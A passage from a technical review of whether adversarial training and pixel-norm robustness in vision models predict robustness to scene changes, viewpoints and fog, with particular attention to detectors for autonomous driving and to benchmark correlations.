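An appendix to the first version describes an attempt to get both kinds of robustness by tuning the detector twice, for 6,000 iterations each time.

| Order of tuning | mAP on scene changes | mAP on pixel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel attacks, then scene changes | 73.8 | 7.65 |
| Scene changes, then pixel attacks | 65.7 | 75.15 |

Tuning on pixel-attacked images raised the detector's score on such images from 0.05 to 75.15, so a failure to learn from them doesn't explain why the tuning didn't help with moved cars.

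Tuning on scene changes alone gave a scene-change score of 72.63, and adding a round of pixel tuning first gave 73.8, which is practically the same. When the pixel round came second, the score fell from 72.63 to 65.7, losing almost half of the gain from scene tuning. Jain and colleagues conclude that the order made no great difference to scene robustness, but the 8-point gap between the two orders seems large when the whole gain was 15.

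Some of that loss may be forgetting that is unrelated to pixel attacks. A network trained for thousands of steps on new images often gets worse at what it learned before, and the collapse to 7.65 in the other order looks like the same effect. Tuning the scene-trained detector on ordinary images for another 6,000 iterations would have shown how much it forgets without pixel attacks. Without that comparison, the two-round results are good evidence that robustness to one kind of change doesn't protect robustness to the other, but weaker evidence that pixel training damages scene robustness.

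### A fixed set of attacked images

A more serious limitation is that Jain and colleagues trained on one fixed set of attacked images, whereas full adversarial training recomputes the attacks as the detector learns. They also don't state the pixel budget. The detector may therefore have learned to cope with those particular attacks without gaining much pixel-norm robustness. If so, the experiment provides little evidence about how pixel-norm robustness would affect scene failures.

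Their classification experiments altered the pose and shape of rendered objects. Retraining ResNet-50 on counterexamples from one attack method raised its accuracy on existing counterexamples from 46.9% to 94.6%. But when they ran the same method again on a retrained classifier, its accuracy was only 50.0%, compared with 54.7% without retraining. Retraining on counterexamples from two other methods worked better, with accuracies of 77.1% and 73.3% under the same new attack. A gain on a fixed test set can therefore either hold up or disappear when someone searches for new counterexamples, and the same caveat applies to the 72.76 for scene-trained SqueezeDet.

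The pixel-trained detector's relative robustness, τ, is 56.7 − 57.78 ≈ −1.1. Its effective robustness can't be calculated without the missing scores on unaltered images, so pixel training may still have made the detector less sensitive to scene changes.

The 2020 revision concentrates on classification and moves the detection experiments to an appendix, which drops the comparison with pixel training. It still reports the score of 72.76 but describes it as a gain of 7 points instead of 15. The 7-point gain is measured from 65.9, the score in the preliminary tests, where the detector had scored 99.4 on unaltered images. The 57.78 is the better baseline because it comes from the same 882 images as the 72.76.

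The revision also tests a second detector, YOLOv3, trained on KITTI, the real-world driving dataset that Virtual KITTI imitates. YOLOv3 scored 91.28 on ordinary test images and 87.50 on the counterexamples that the attack had found for SqueezeDet, a loss of about 4 points where SqueezeDet had lost 28. Most of these scene failures were therefore specific to the network under attack, much like pixel attacks. By contrast, YOLOv3 failed on three quarters of the random poses from Alcorn and colleagues that had fooled another network. Large changes of pose seem to expose weaknesses that networks share, while a search that makes small, carefully chosen changes finds weaknesses specific to one network. Evidence that pixel training doesn't fix SqueezeDet's specific weaknesses is only indirect evidence about the shared ones, which matter more on a road.

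### Adversarial training on viewpoints

Adversarial training can work very well on scene changes when the attack itself changes the scene. Alcorn and colleagues had tried training on adversarial poses, but this helped only with objects that the network had seen in training, according to Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*. Their own method does better on unseen objects. It looks for network weights w that solve

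min over w of Σᵢ max over pᵢ of { E[ L(w, R(v), yᵢ) ] + λ H(pᵢ) },

where the viewpoint v of object i comes from a distribution pᵢ, R renders the object from that viewpoint, and H is the entropy, which is larger when the distribution is more spread out. This is the formula for pixel adversarial training with a distribution of camera positions in place of the pixel change δ. The entropy term keeps the attack from settling on one bad angle, which the network could learn to handle while still failing elsewhere.

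The attack models each distribution of viewpoints as a mixture of 15 bell-shaped clusters. Updating every distribution at each step would take too long, so the method updates the distributions for a random selection of objects in each pass through the data. Objects of the same class can also use each other's distributions, because networks tend to misclassify similar objects, such as sofas, from similar angles. The training data combine the rendered views with ordinary ImageNet photographs.

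In the extended version of the paper, Ruan and colleagues compare this with simpler ways of adding rendered views.

| Rendered views added in training | ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | ResNet-50, adversarial viewpoints | ViT-B/16, adversarial viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.60% | 8.98% | 29.10% |
| Common views | 85.76% | 19.30% | 46.48% |
| Random views | 85.82% | 33.52% | 67.34% |
| Adversarial views | 85.70% | 59.61% | 83.13% |

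For ResNet-50, training on random views produced about half of the total gain, and searching for difficult views produced the rest. Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed, whereas pixel adversarial training usually lowers it. One likely reason is that a view from an awkward angle is still a picture of the object, so the network can learn it without giving up features that are useful elsewhere.

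The gains were much smaller on real images than on rendered ones. On frames from videos of everyday objects, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 81.42% to 86.93% for cameras and from 60.19% to 63.40% for computers, but only from 76.28% to 76.73% for shoes. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs with unusual poses and backgrounds, it rose from 35.92% to 37.39%. Real photographs contain fewer extreme viewpoints than an attack would use, so there is less to gain.

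Ruan and colleagues also used their attack to build ImageNet-V+, a benchmark of about 100,000 images of 1,000 synthetic objects from difficult viewpoints. They tested 40 ImageNet models on it, including some with pixel adversarial training, and report that these performed poorly. The best of the 40, a large transformer trained by filling in hidden parts of images, scored 29.37%, so no pixel-trained model scored higher than that.

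This is fairly strong evidence that pixel adversarial training doesn't solve the viewpoint problem, but much weaker evidence that the training makes no difference, because ordinary models also did badly. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 15.74%, so a pixel-trained one scoring 20% would still be poor but an improvement, while one scoring 10% would be worse. Finding out whether the training helps or hurts would require comparing the same architecture trained with and without pixel attacks, preferably with similar ordinary accuracy.

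ImageNet-V+ also makes the viewpoint-trained models look better than they are. Ordinary ViT-B/16 scored 11.80% and the viewpoint-trained version 75.49%, but the attack had chosen the images to fool an ordinary ViT-B/16. The benchmark draws on the same collection of 1,000 objects as viewpoint training, which used nine tenths of them. The earlier comparison between random and adversarial views is a fairer measure of the training's effect.

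### Lidar in real fog

The best evidence that adversarial training can reduce scene failures comes from lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses. In *Improving Weather-based OOD Generalisation in Lidar-based Object Detection Models via Adversarial Training* (2025), Batten and Lomuscio report that a form of adversarial training improved a lidar detector's performance in real fog. The detector, PointRCNN, finds cars, cyclists and pedestrians in a cloud of measured points. They trained it on 3,469 clear-weather scans and tested it on 1,732 foggy ones.

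Fog affects lidar in two ways. It weakens the pulse that comes back from an object at distance R by a factor of

e^(−2αR),

where α depends on the density of the fog. With α = 0.03 per metre, for instance, the return from a car at 30 metres has 17% of its clear-weather strength, and the return from a car at 60 metres has 3%. The fog also reflects some of the light itself. If that reflection is stronger than the one from the car, the scanner records a point in the fog, close to the sensor, and the point on the car is lost.

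Before attacking a scan, Batten and Lomuscio imitated this second effect without simulating the optics. They gave each point a score that rises with its brightness and falls steeply with its distance, then moved the lowest-scoring points along the line of sight to a ring near the scanner. The attack then shifted every point slightly to raise the detector's loss. It could change each coordinate by at most 0.1%, so a point 30 metres ahead could move up to 3 centimetres in that direction. Fog can bring the same point many metres closer, so any benefit from the small shifts would have to come from something other than reproducing what fog does.

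For objects that the benchmark rates as easy, adding these rearranged and attacked scans to the clear ones raised mAP in fog from 39.5 to 45.0 for cars and from 19.5 to 32.4 for pedestrians, but lowered it from 21.0 to 19.9 for cyclists. The pedestrian score in clear weather fell from 35.4 to 33.3, so the improvement in fog can't come from a generally better pedestrian detector.

Measuring what the attack contributed requires separating its effect from that of the rearrangement. The table gives the fog scores for objects of medium difficulty.

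| Training scans | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 40.0 | 21.0 | 17.5 |
| Clear, attacked | 34.3 | 15.0 | 26.4 |
| Rearranged | 36.6 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| Rearranged, attacked | 36.3 | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| Clear, plus simulated fog | 43.3 | 18.9 | 24.2 |
| Clear, plus rearranged and attacked | 45.1 | 19.9 | 30.4 |

(The easy group gives the same picture except for one number. With attacks and no rearrangement, easy pedestrians scored 17.6, well below the 26.4 for medium ones. In every other row the easy pedestrians scored higher, so the 17.6 may be a misprint.)

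For cars, training with the attack lowered the score by almost 6 points on clear scans and made no real difference on rearranged ones. The score improved to 45.1 only when the detector also trained on clear scans. Batten and Lomuscio didn't test training on clear scans combined with rearranged ones that had no attack, so the results don't show how much of the gain, if any, came from the attack.

For pedestrians, however, attacking the training scans raised the score in fog by about 9 points, whether or not the points had first been moved to imitate fog. With training on clear scans, the clear-weather score was almost the same without attacks (32.8) as with them (32.9), so both τ and effective robustness rose. Defenders of pixel-norm robustness would predict this result, in which training against tiny worst-case changes improved detection under a large natural change without using any knowledge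 of fog.

It isn't clear why this happened only for pedestrians. A distant pedestrian reflects only a few pulses, so a detector might depend on the exact position of each point, and the attack would remove that dependence. But a cyclist also reflects few pulses, and attacks on clear scans lowered the cyclist score by 6 points. Batten and Lomuscio found that the best budget was smaller for cyclists and pedestrians than for cars, and that results depended heavily on the training schedule. They don't report how much the scores vary between repeated runs. A second detector or dataset might well give a different pattern.

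The result is harder still to apply to cameras. Even a tiny lidar attack changes geometry by moving points in the scan, as fog does, whereas a pixel attack changes brightness. The closest comparable evidence for camera images comes from Yin and colleagues, who found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with synthetic fog.

### Newer driving networks

Research on current driving networks has mostly tested other combinations. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, retrained a YOLOv8 detector on attacked pictures of stop signs and tested each version against attacks it hadn't trained on. Training with Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, raised mAP from 70.49 to 98.85 under random noise and from 72.65 to 85.60 under a simple one-step pixel attack. Under RP2,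 which designs a pattern for the sign's surface that works from different distances and angles, mAP fell slightly, from 88.97 to 85.61.

Training on the RP2 patterns was worse, lowering the score to 55.13 under noise and 40.78 under the one-step attack. RP2 patterns change an object's surface, so these results suggest that neither kind of training substitutes for the other. However, the results have the same weakness as Jain's experiment, because each version trained on a fixed set of 416 attacked images. The Auto-PGD attack was also surprisingly weak, since the original detector scored 95.09 on those images, far better than under random noise.

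The same researchers retrained Supercombo, the network that estimates the distance to the car in front in the driver-assistance system openpilot. Training on a mixture of four attacks reduced the average error under Auto-PGD from 34.45 to 5.84 metres for cars within 20 metres. For cars 60 to 80 metres away, the retrained network underestimated the distance by an average of 43 metres under random noise, compared with an average error of 0.14 metres for the original network. The retrained network's average errors at that range were below 1.5 metres under all the other attacks, so the 43-metre figure could be a mistake or a fluke. If it is real, retraining made the network more robust for nearby cars but less robust for distant ones, and an average over all distances could easily hide that.

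Two other studies include weather. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) trains networks that turn camera images into a driving plan. It adds noise at each stage of the network during training, guided by the overall driving objective, and reports better resilience in CARLA, even under natural corruption. *RESBev* (2026) trains a system for bird's-eye maps on two pixel attacks together with fog, brightness changes and lost camera frames. It also tests the system on snow, darkness, noise, a failed camera and another pixel attack, none of which occurred in training. Training on this mix is a sensible way to build a robust system, but any success in snow may come from the fog in the training data rather than the pixel attacks. Only a comparison with a version trained without the pixel attacks could show what they added.

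Training directly on the scene change still helps newer networks. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) designs paint patterns that make bird's-eye-view detectors miss a vehicle or draw the wrong box for it. Tuning the detectors on 500 images of camouflaged vehicles restored much of their performance, with scores of 0.615 for BEVFormer-base and 0.567 for CVT. The test apparently used the same kind of camouflage as the training, so it doesn't show whether the gains extend to other paint or other scene changes.

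### What carries over, and when

Training against pixel attacks helps most reliably with random noise. The stop-sign result agrees with the CIFAR-10 experiments and with the theory that links adversarial distance to errors under random noise. Such training is useful for a camera that has a poor sensor or works at night, as long as the main problem is noise and not the low contrast that comes with it.

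Pixel training helped least with changes of position, angle and shape. Training SqueezeDet on pixel-attacked images did not protect it against moved and deformed cars, and pixel-trained classifiers did badly from difficult viewpoints. Neither test is decisive, since one used a fixed set of attacks and the other had no reported matched pair. But both results are consistent with the fact that a turned car shows surfaces that were not in the original picture, and training on small changes to that picture does not teach a network what those surfaces look like.

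The effect of adversarial training is hardest to predict in fog. It hurt performance on small foggy photographs. In the lidar experiment, when the training scans had no rearranged points, it improved detection of pedestrians but worsened detection of cars and cyclists. A carmaker therefore can't assume that adversarial training will help or hurt its own detector in fog. It would have to compare the detector with a copy trained without attacks, in the type of fog that matters to it, and check each class separately, because mAP averaged over the classes could show no change while detection improved for pedestrians and worsened for cyclists.

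The SqueezeDet results suggest that a detector that needs both kinds of robustness shouldn't be trained for one after the other. Mixing pixel attacks and scene changes in every batch, as *RESBev* does with its corruptions, seems more promising, because the network can't lose one kind of robustness while it learns the other. The mixture should still include the scene changes that matter, since training on them has worked better than training on pixel attacks instead in the direct comparisons so far.

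## Whether pixel robustness or ordinary accuracy better predicts results across models

A carmaker comparing several detectors for use in fog might not need to run a pixel attack at all. A third view holds that a network's ordinary accuracy, its training data and its backbone are better guides to its performance in changed conditions than any pixel-norm test. (The backbone is the part of a network that extracts features from the image, before other parts draw boxes or label pixels. Many detectors share the same few backbones.)

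Much of the evidence for this view comes from classifiers. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's accuracy on ordinary test images with its accuracy on shifted ones. They rescaled both accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, and fitted a straight line. The table shows R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

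| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's | 219 | 0.996 |
| Synthetic fog on CIFAR-10 | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| Rendered objects with changed lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Synthetic brightness on CIFAR-10 | 519 | 0.940 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
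| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |
| Random noise on CIFAR-10 | not given | 0.44 |

Models usually lost accuracy under these shifts, but where R² was high, models that were more accurate on ordinary images were nearly always more accurate on shifted images too. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images changed both accuracies, but the model stayed on the same fitted line relating them.

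Of these tests, the one with rendered objects is the closest to a scene change. The networks had to estimate an object's pose, and the shifted images had different lighting and textures. Across 39 models, ordinary performance predicted performance on the shifted images with an R² of 0.975, so a pixel test could add little to the prediction. But the shift didn't include fog or unusual viewpoints, so the result covers only some of the changes that matter on a road.

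### Why the line appears, and what breaks it

Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple model. Suppose there are two classes with centres at μ and −μ, and every image differs from its class centre by random noise of standard deviation σ. A linear classifier with direction θ (a vector of length 1) then has an accuracy of Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now let the shift change the class centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the noise to γσ. Substituting these into the formula for accuracy gives

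Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ.

In an image with d pixel values, θ·Δ is typically around 1/√d, so the last term is almost zero. This leaves the same line, with slope α/γ, for every classifier. With a slope of 0.7, for instance, an ordinary accuracy of 80% becomes 72%, and 90% becomes 82%.

This argument holds only if Δ is independent of the models. If someone chooses Δ after seeing the models, θ·Δ can be large for some and small for others, so two equally accurate models can perform very differently under the shift. Miller and colleagues liken this to pixel attacks, under which models with similar ordinary accuracy can have very different scores. The same should be true of a search for semantic counterexamples, because it selects scene parameters that worsen a particular network's performance. Ordinary accuracy therefore predicts average performance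 in fog better than it predicts worst-case performance over a range of scenes.

The model also explains why random noise fits the line poorly. The formula assumes that a shift only rescales the spread of the data, but noise of equal strength in every direction changes the data's shape. When Miller and colleagues added noise with the same covariance as CIFAR-10 images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. Adversarial training also helps most reliably against noise, so pixel robustness may add useful information where ordinary accuracy predicts worst.

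### When higher ordinary accuracy means lower shifted accuracy

One medical dataset doesn't follow the line at all. Networks that were 95% accurate at detecting tumours in tissue images from the hospitals in their training data were between 50% (chance) and 95% accurate on images from a new hospital.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied this dataset more closely. They retrained the last layer of ten networks, which differed only in their random starting point, for 1 to 10 passes through the data. Among the versions of a single network, higher ordinary accuracy often went with lower accuracy at the new hospital. The pattern became clearer when they produced more varied models by training 24 last layers at once with a penalty for relying on the same features. Among these models, accuracy at the new hospital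 first rose with ordinary accuracy and then fell. The researchers also found inverse relationships, to different degrees, on four of five other datasets.

This happens because some features help under one set of conditions and mislead under another. For example, a car detector trained in sunshine might learn to rely on the dark shadow under each car. This would raise its ordinary mAP, but cars in fog have no sharp shadows, so a detector that didn't use shadows might do better there despite scoring lower in sunshine. Teney and colleagues prove for linear models that, when the shift is large enough, adding a misleading feature lowers the error on ordinary data and raises it on shifted data.

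They also show how earlier studies could have missed the pattern. When they plotted all ten networks together using only the versions trained for 10 passes, the inverse relationship disappeared. The models formed a vertical band, with similar ordinary accuracy but very different shifted accuracy. A carmaker that shortlists only the detectors with the highest mAP could miss the pattern in much the same way.

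Teney and colleagues say it is difficult to estimate how often this happens. Their normally trained models differed little in ordinary accuracy, so the finding doesn't contradict a broad trend from weak models to strong ones. But choosing between suppliers usually means comparing detectors with similar mAP, and ordinary accuracy could easily favor the wrong one. A second measure would be valuable in that case if it predicted robustness to scene changes.

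### Pixel robustness across 204 ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues tested whether pixel robustness could be that second measure. Their 2020 study evaluated 204 ImageNet models, which are now dated. Of these, 78 were trained normally, 86 used a method meant to make them robust, and 30 were trained on much more data. The 213 test conditions included 100-step PGD attacks with l-infinity budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255 and l-2 budgets of 0.1 and 0.5.

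Effective robustness, the accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts, was calculated for each model under both synthetic and natural shifts. On ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's, effective robustness had a correlation of −0.05 with robustness to pixel attacks and 0.24 with robustness to common corruptions. An appendix gives correlations for all seven natural shifts, with slightly different values for ImageNetV2. These correlations exclude the normally trained models, which define the baseline.

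| Natural shift | Pixel attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs (ImageNetV2) | −0.04 | 0.25 |
| Objects in varied scenes (ObjectNet) | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| Single video frames, first set | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Single video frames, second set | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Worst of neighbouring frames, first set | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Worst of neighbouring frames, second set | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Photographs that fooled a ResNet-50 (ImageNet-A) | −0.12 | 0.02 |

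ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual poses and against unusual backgrounds, is the closest of these datasets to the case of a turned car. On ObjectNet, pixel robustness had a slightly negative correlation with effective robustness, so it would not have helped in choosing a model for unusual poses.

Models that were unusually robust to synthetic fog tended to do unusually badly on neighbouring video frames. The correlation was −0.64 in the first set, compared with +0.84 for pixel robustness. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine detail and more sensitive to fog. A buyer who chose a classifier for its steadiness between frames could well have chosen one that handles fog poorly.

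Robustness to some individual corruptions predicted effective robustness better than the average across corruptions did. Robustness to synthetic brightness had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and 0.48 on ObjectNet. But models trained on brightened images didn't gain much effective robustness on either dataset. Robustness to a corruption can therefore help rank models even when training on that corruption isn't useful.

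Taori and colleagues cite a video study by Gu and colleagues that found correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under colour corruptions. Taori and colleagues themselves found correlations between about 0.1 and 0.5 for such corruptions. Much of the difference probably comes from ordinary accuracy, which is why comparisons need to control for it.

### More data, and images chosen to fool one model

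The evidence is weaker for the second part of the accuracy view, which concerns training data. On ImageNetV2, a model trained on 11,000 classes instead of the usual 1,000 had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. But a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.2. Taori and colleagues also trained models on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet. Their accuracy fell, but they stayed on the line, so the number of images alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. More varied data could, though the study didn't test this separately.

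*Accuracy on the Line* hints at which kind of variety might help. Pretraining on ImageNet moved the wildlife models onto a different line but left the satellite models on the same one. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from many viewpoints, which would help with wildlife photos taken from new angles but not with satellite images, which are always taken from overhead. If so, a car detector that must handle unusual viewpoints needs training images taken from them, and a supplier could describe those images to a buyer without running any attack.

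ImageNet-A contains images selected because a particular ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models less accurate than that ResNet-50 scored close to chance on these images. Among more accurate models, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A. Rendered scenes chosen to defeat one detector could mislead in the same way, by being much harder for that detector and weaker ones than for newer ones. This is another reason to read ImageNet-V+ scores cautiously. A fair ranking would require repeating the search against every detector.

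### Neighbouring frames and artistic renditions

Pixel robustness correlates strongly with results on neighbouring video frames, which is the main exception in its favour. In this test, a model is wrong if it misclassifies a video frame or any of up to 20 similar frames around it. Successive frames look almost the same to a person, so this is the natural shift most like a small pixel change. Pixel-robust models gained on average 6.7 points of effective robustness on the first set of videos and 4.9 on the second.

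However, these gains didn't make the models more accurate. Taori and colleagues could compare the ResNet-50 versions with a normally trained ResNet-50. On average, these versions gained 4.3 points in effective robustness on the first set, but their accuracy on the worst frame was 8.5 points lower than the normal network's. On the second set, it was 0.7 points lower.

EfficientNet-L2, a large model trained without pixel attacks, combined high accuracy with effective robustness of 2.4 and 7.4 points on the two sets. Its training data included 300 million images that it had labeled itself. So adversarial training isn't the only way to make predictions steadier across frames, and it may not be the best.

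ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, is a more surprising exception. One model that combined adversarial training with layers designed to remove noise gained 22.7 points of effective robustness and 5.7 points of accuracy. AdvProp, which also trains on pixel attacks, had the highest accuracy of any model without extra training data, at 57.8%. Both results fit Chen and colleagues' evidence that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape, since a painting of a car keeps its shape but changes its texture.

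Even here, the correlation between pixel robustness and effective robustness across models was only 0.30. Some models trained on extra data also gained up to 29.1 points, although their data may have included paintings and drawings. Pixel robustness could plausibly help with unusual paintwork on a car, which changes the surface much as a rendition does, but these results aren't a direct test of that.

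### Segmentation models and detectors

Driving networks mostly label pixels or detect objects, so a benchmark of these tasks is more relevant than a benchmark of image classification. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) includes 6,139 evaluations of 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, and summarises each model's robustness with two worst-case scores.

The attack score is the model's lowest mIoU or mAP under several attacks of 20 steps each. Segmentation models are tested with PGD and two variants designed for labelling pixels, while detectors are tested with PGD and a version without the random start. The corruption score is the lowest result over the 15 common corruptions at severity 3 out of 5. For detectors, it also includes eight of the 3D corruptions, which take depth into account. If a segmentation model scores 60 under brightness, 40 in fog and 12 under noise, its corruption score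 is 12. Two models with the same score may therefore do worst under different corruptions.

The main comparisons use general photographs: ADE20K for segmentation and MS-COCO for detection.

| Comparison across models | Segmentation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary score and corruption score | some correlation | strong correlation |
| Ordinary score and attack score | strong under l-2 attacks only | weak or none |
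| Attack score and corruption score | positive but not strong, under l-2 attacks only | none |

These conclusions come from scatter plots without published correlation coefficients, and the paper is inconsistent about segmentation. Its main text describes the link between l-2 attacks and corruptions as positive but not strong, and an appendix says the correlation isn't high, but the summary table lists a strong one. The more cautious descriptions seem safer because they refer to that link specifically.

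For detectors, ordinary mAP predicted corruption scores well, but attack scores did not predict them at all. Detectors with transformer backbones did clearly better under corruption than those with convolutional backbones, except ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional backbone that did about as well. Under pixel attacks, the two types performed nearly equally. The number of parameters correlated only moderately with any of the scores.

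Robustness to corruption and robustness to attack can differ widely in the same detector. TOOD had rather high corruption scores, but its attack score was fairly high with a transformer backbone and among the lowest with a ConvNeXt one. GLIP, a detector trained on images paired with text, did relatively well on ordinary images, under attack and under corruption, but it used a large transformer backbone, so its language training may not be the reason.

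The benchmark also includes Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from Germany and neighbouring countries taken in ordinary weather. The l-infinity attacks again reduced almost all the segmentation models' scores to near zero. Models were trained and scored separately on ADE20K and Cityscapes. Their ordinary scores agreed closely between the two datasets, but their corruption and l-2 attack scores agreed only weakly. A supplier's attack result on general photographs may therefore be a poor guide to the same architecture's attack result on street photographs, even without fog or low sun.

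### Synthetic weather and real weather

Corruption scores are useful to a carmaker only if they reflect performance in real weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested this for segmentation models trained on Cityscapes. They compared the models' mIoU on synthetically corrupted Cityscapes images with their mIoU on ACDC, a set of real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

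| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, and that researchers don't need to photograph real bad weather to compare models. That is reasonable for a rough ranking over mixed conditions, but it is a poor conclusion for a requirement about fog. The frost corruption, which lays a picture of ice crystals over the photograph, predicted performance in real fog better than the fog corruption did, perhaps partly because the fog corruption ignores distance. Visual realism isn't a dependable guide either, since synthetic snow looks quite unlike real snow but gave the best match.

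These correlations are also uncertain. The paper lists 26 combinations of architecture and backbone for Cityscapes. If each supplied one point, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.65 for fog and from 0.72 to 0.94 for snow. The difference between fog and snow is probably real, but the true correlation for fog could be close to zero or fairly strong. (Many of the models are close relatives, so the real uncertainty is larger.)

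Ordinary accuracy could again be responsible for much of the agreement, because the study compares raw mIoU. The correlation between scores A and B that remains after accounting for ordinary accuracy C is

r(AB given C) = (r_AB − r_AC · r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²)).

If the average corruption score and the ACDC score each had a correlation of 0.8 with ordinary mIoU (an invented value), the 0.759 correlation between them would shrink to (0.759 − 0.64)/0.36, or 0.33, after controlling for mIoU. That is not far from the weak correlations that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions on new photographs. A buyer who only wants the best model in bad weather doesn't need to know why the scores agree, but ordinary mIoU might predict ACDC results just as well without extra tests.

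Neither 2025 paper plots pixel-attack scores against ACDC scores, which would be the most direct test of whether pixel robustness predicts robustness to real weather. The ordinary Cityscapes models have both kinds of score, so someone could make the comparison without training new models. Only the l-2 attacks could be informative, though, because the l-infinity scores are so close to zero.

### Whether the weak correlation is real

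*SemSegBench & DetecBench* could have missed a correlation between attack and corruption robustness because many scores on both axes were too low to distinguish the models. Nearly all the segmentation models failed under attacks at 8/255. The corruption score for detectors takes the worst result, and it was very low for every detector because a few corruptions, such as fog and two kinds of 3D motion blur, caused almost complete failure. The researchers acknowledge that these scores hardly allow any conclusion about detectors, but their summary still lists the correlation as absent. They also report that their findings hold for average scores, which would partly answer this objection, but they give no correlation coefficient for those scores.

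Two other results in the benchmark suggest that attack strength matters. Most detectors' attack scores correlated highly with ordinary mAP under a weaker, single-step attack, but the correlation was weak or absent with 20 steps. The detectors were the same, so the stronger attack may have removed the differences between them.

Mask2Former, a segmentation model, seemed slightly more robust than the rest under the 20-step attack. When the researchers ran PGD again with 40 steps and a budget of 2/255, its mIoU fell to 0.35%, compared with 3.8% for a SegFormer model. They conclude that Mask2Former is harder to attack rather than more robust. When scores are near zero, a ranking may therefore reflect how well the attack suits each architecture. The test also shows that lowering the budget to 2/255 isn't enough to spread out the scores of normally trained segmentation models.

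Statisticians call the underlying problem range restriction. Suppose that the scene score y depends on the pixel score x as

y = a + bx + e,

where e stands for everything else that affects y. Let r be the correlation over a wide variety of models. Now take a sample in which the standard deviation of x is only a fraction u of its value in the full variety. The slope b and the scatter e stay the same, but x varies less, so it accounts for less of the variation in y. The correlation in the sample is

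r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

With a true correlation of 0.7 and models that span a fifth of the full spread, this gives

r′ = 0.14 / √(0.51 + 0.0196) ≈ 0.19.

The correlation would be 0.44 at half the full spread and 0.10 at a tenth of it. With 61 detectors, the 95% interval around 0.19 runs from about −0.06 to 0.42, so a fairly strong relationship could easily look like no relationship.

When pixel scores are near zero, the correlation may be even lower than the formula predicts, because much of the remaining variation may come from chance in the attack. If half of the variance in the restricted pixel scores is such noise, the expected correlation falls from 0.19 to 0.14. But range restriction doesn't show that the true correlation is 0.7, because a true correlation of zero would produce the same plot. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence either way.

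The ImageNet results need a different explanation, because pixel robustness varied widely among those models. With budgets of at most 2/255, average accuracy under attack ranged from around 20% for many normally trained models to over 60% for the most robust. But there was very little effective robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict. Nearly all the models were within about two points of the line for ImageNetV2, and sampling error on a test set of 10,000 photographs is about half a point.

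On artistic renditions, by contrast, effective robustness varied by more than 20 points, but the correlation with pixel robustness was still only 0.30. So the link probably really is weak for classifiers under large natural shifts, except on neighbouring frames. The 2025 results don't settle whether it is also weak for detectors and segmentation models.

### How to measure the correlation properly

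A better study would start with models that differ widely in pixel robustness but have similar ordinary accuracy. Some such models already exist. *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, for example, collects published results for the segmentation network PSPNet with and without adversarial training.

| PSPNet version | Ordinary mIoU | mIoU under the strongest listed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 76.90% | 0.13% |
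| Standard adversarial training | 74.78% | 17.05% |
| A refined version of adversarial training | 75.98% | 23.04% |

UPerNet, a different architecture trained with another kind of adversarial training, reached 34.6% under an even stronger set of attacks, and its ordinary mIoU was 75.2%. So attack scores can range from 0 to about 35% among models that differ by only about 2 points in ordinary mIoU. These models are close to ideal for separating pixel robustness from ordinary accuracy, but the paper gives no corruption or ACDC scores for them. Running them on ACDC would be an easy first test.

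A full study for driving could train several detector architectures at a range of budgets, such as 0, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8/255, and repeat each run with different random seeds. It could report the budget at which each detector loses half of its ordinary mAP, instead of the mAP at one fixed budget. This measure never reaches a floor, so it can distinguish among fragile detectors as well as among robust ones.

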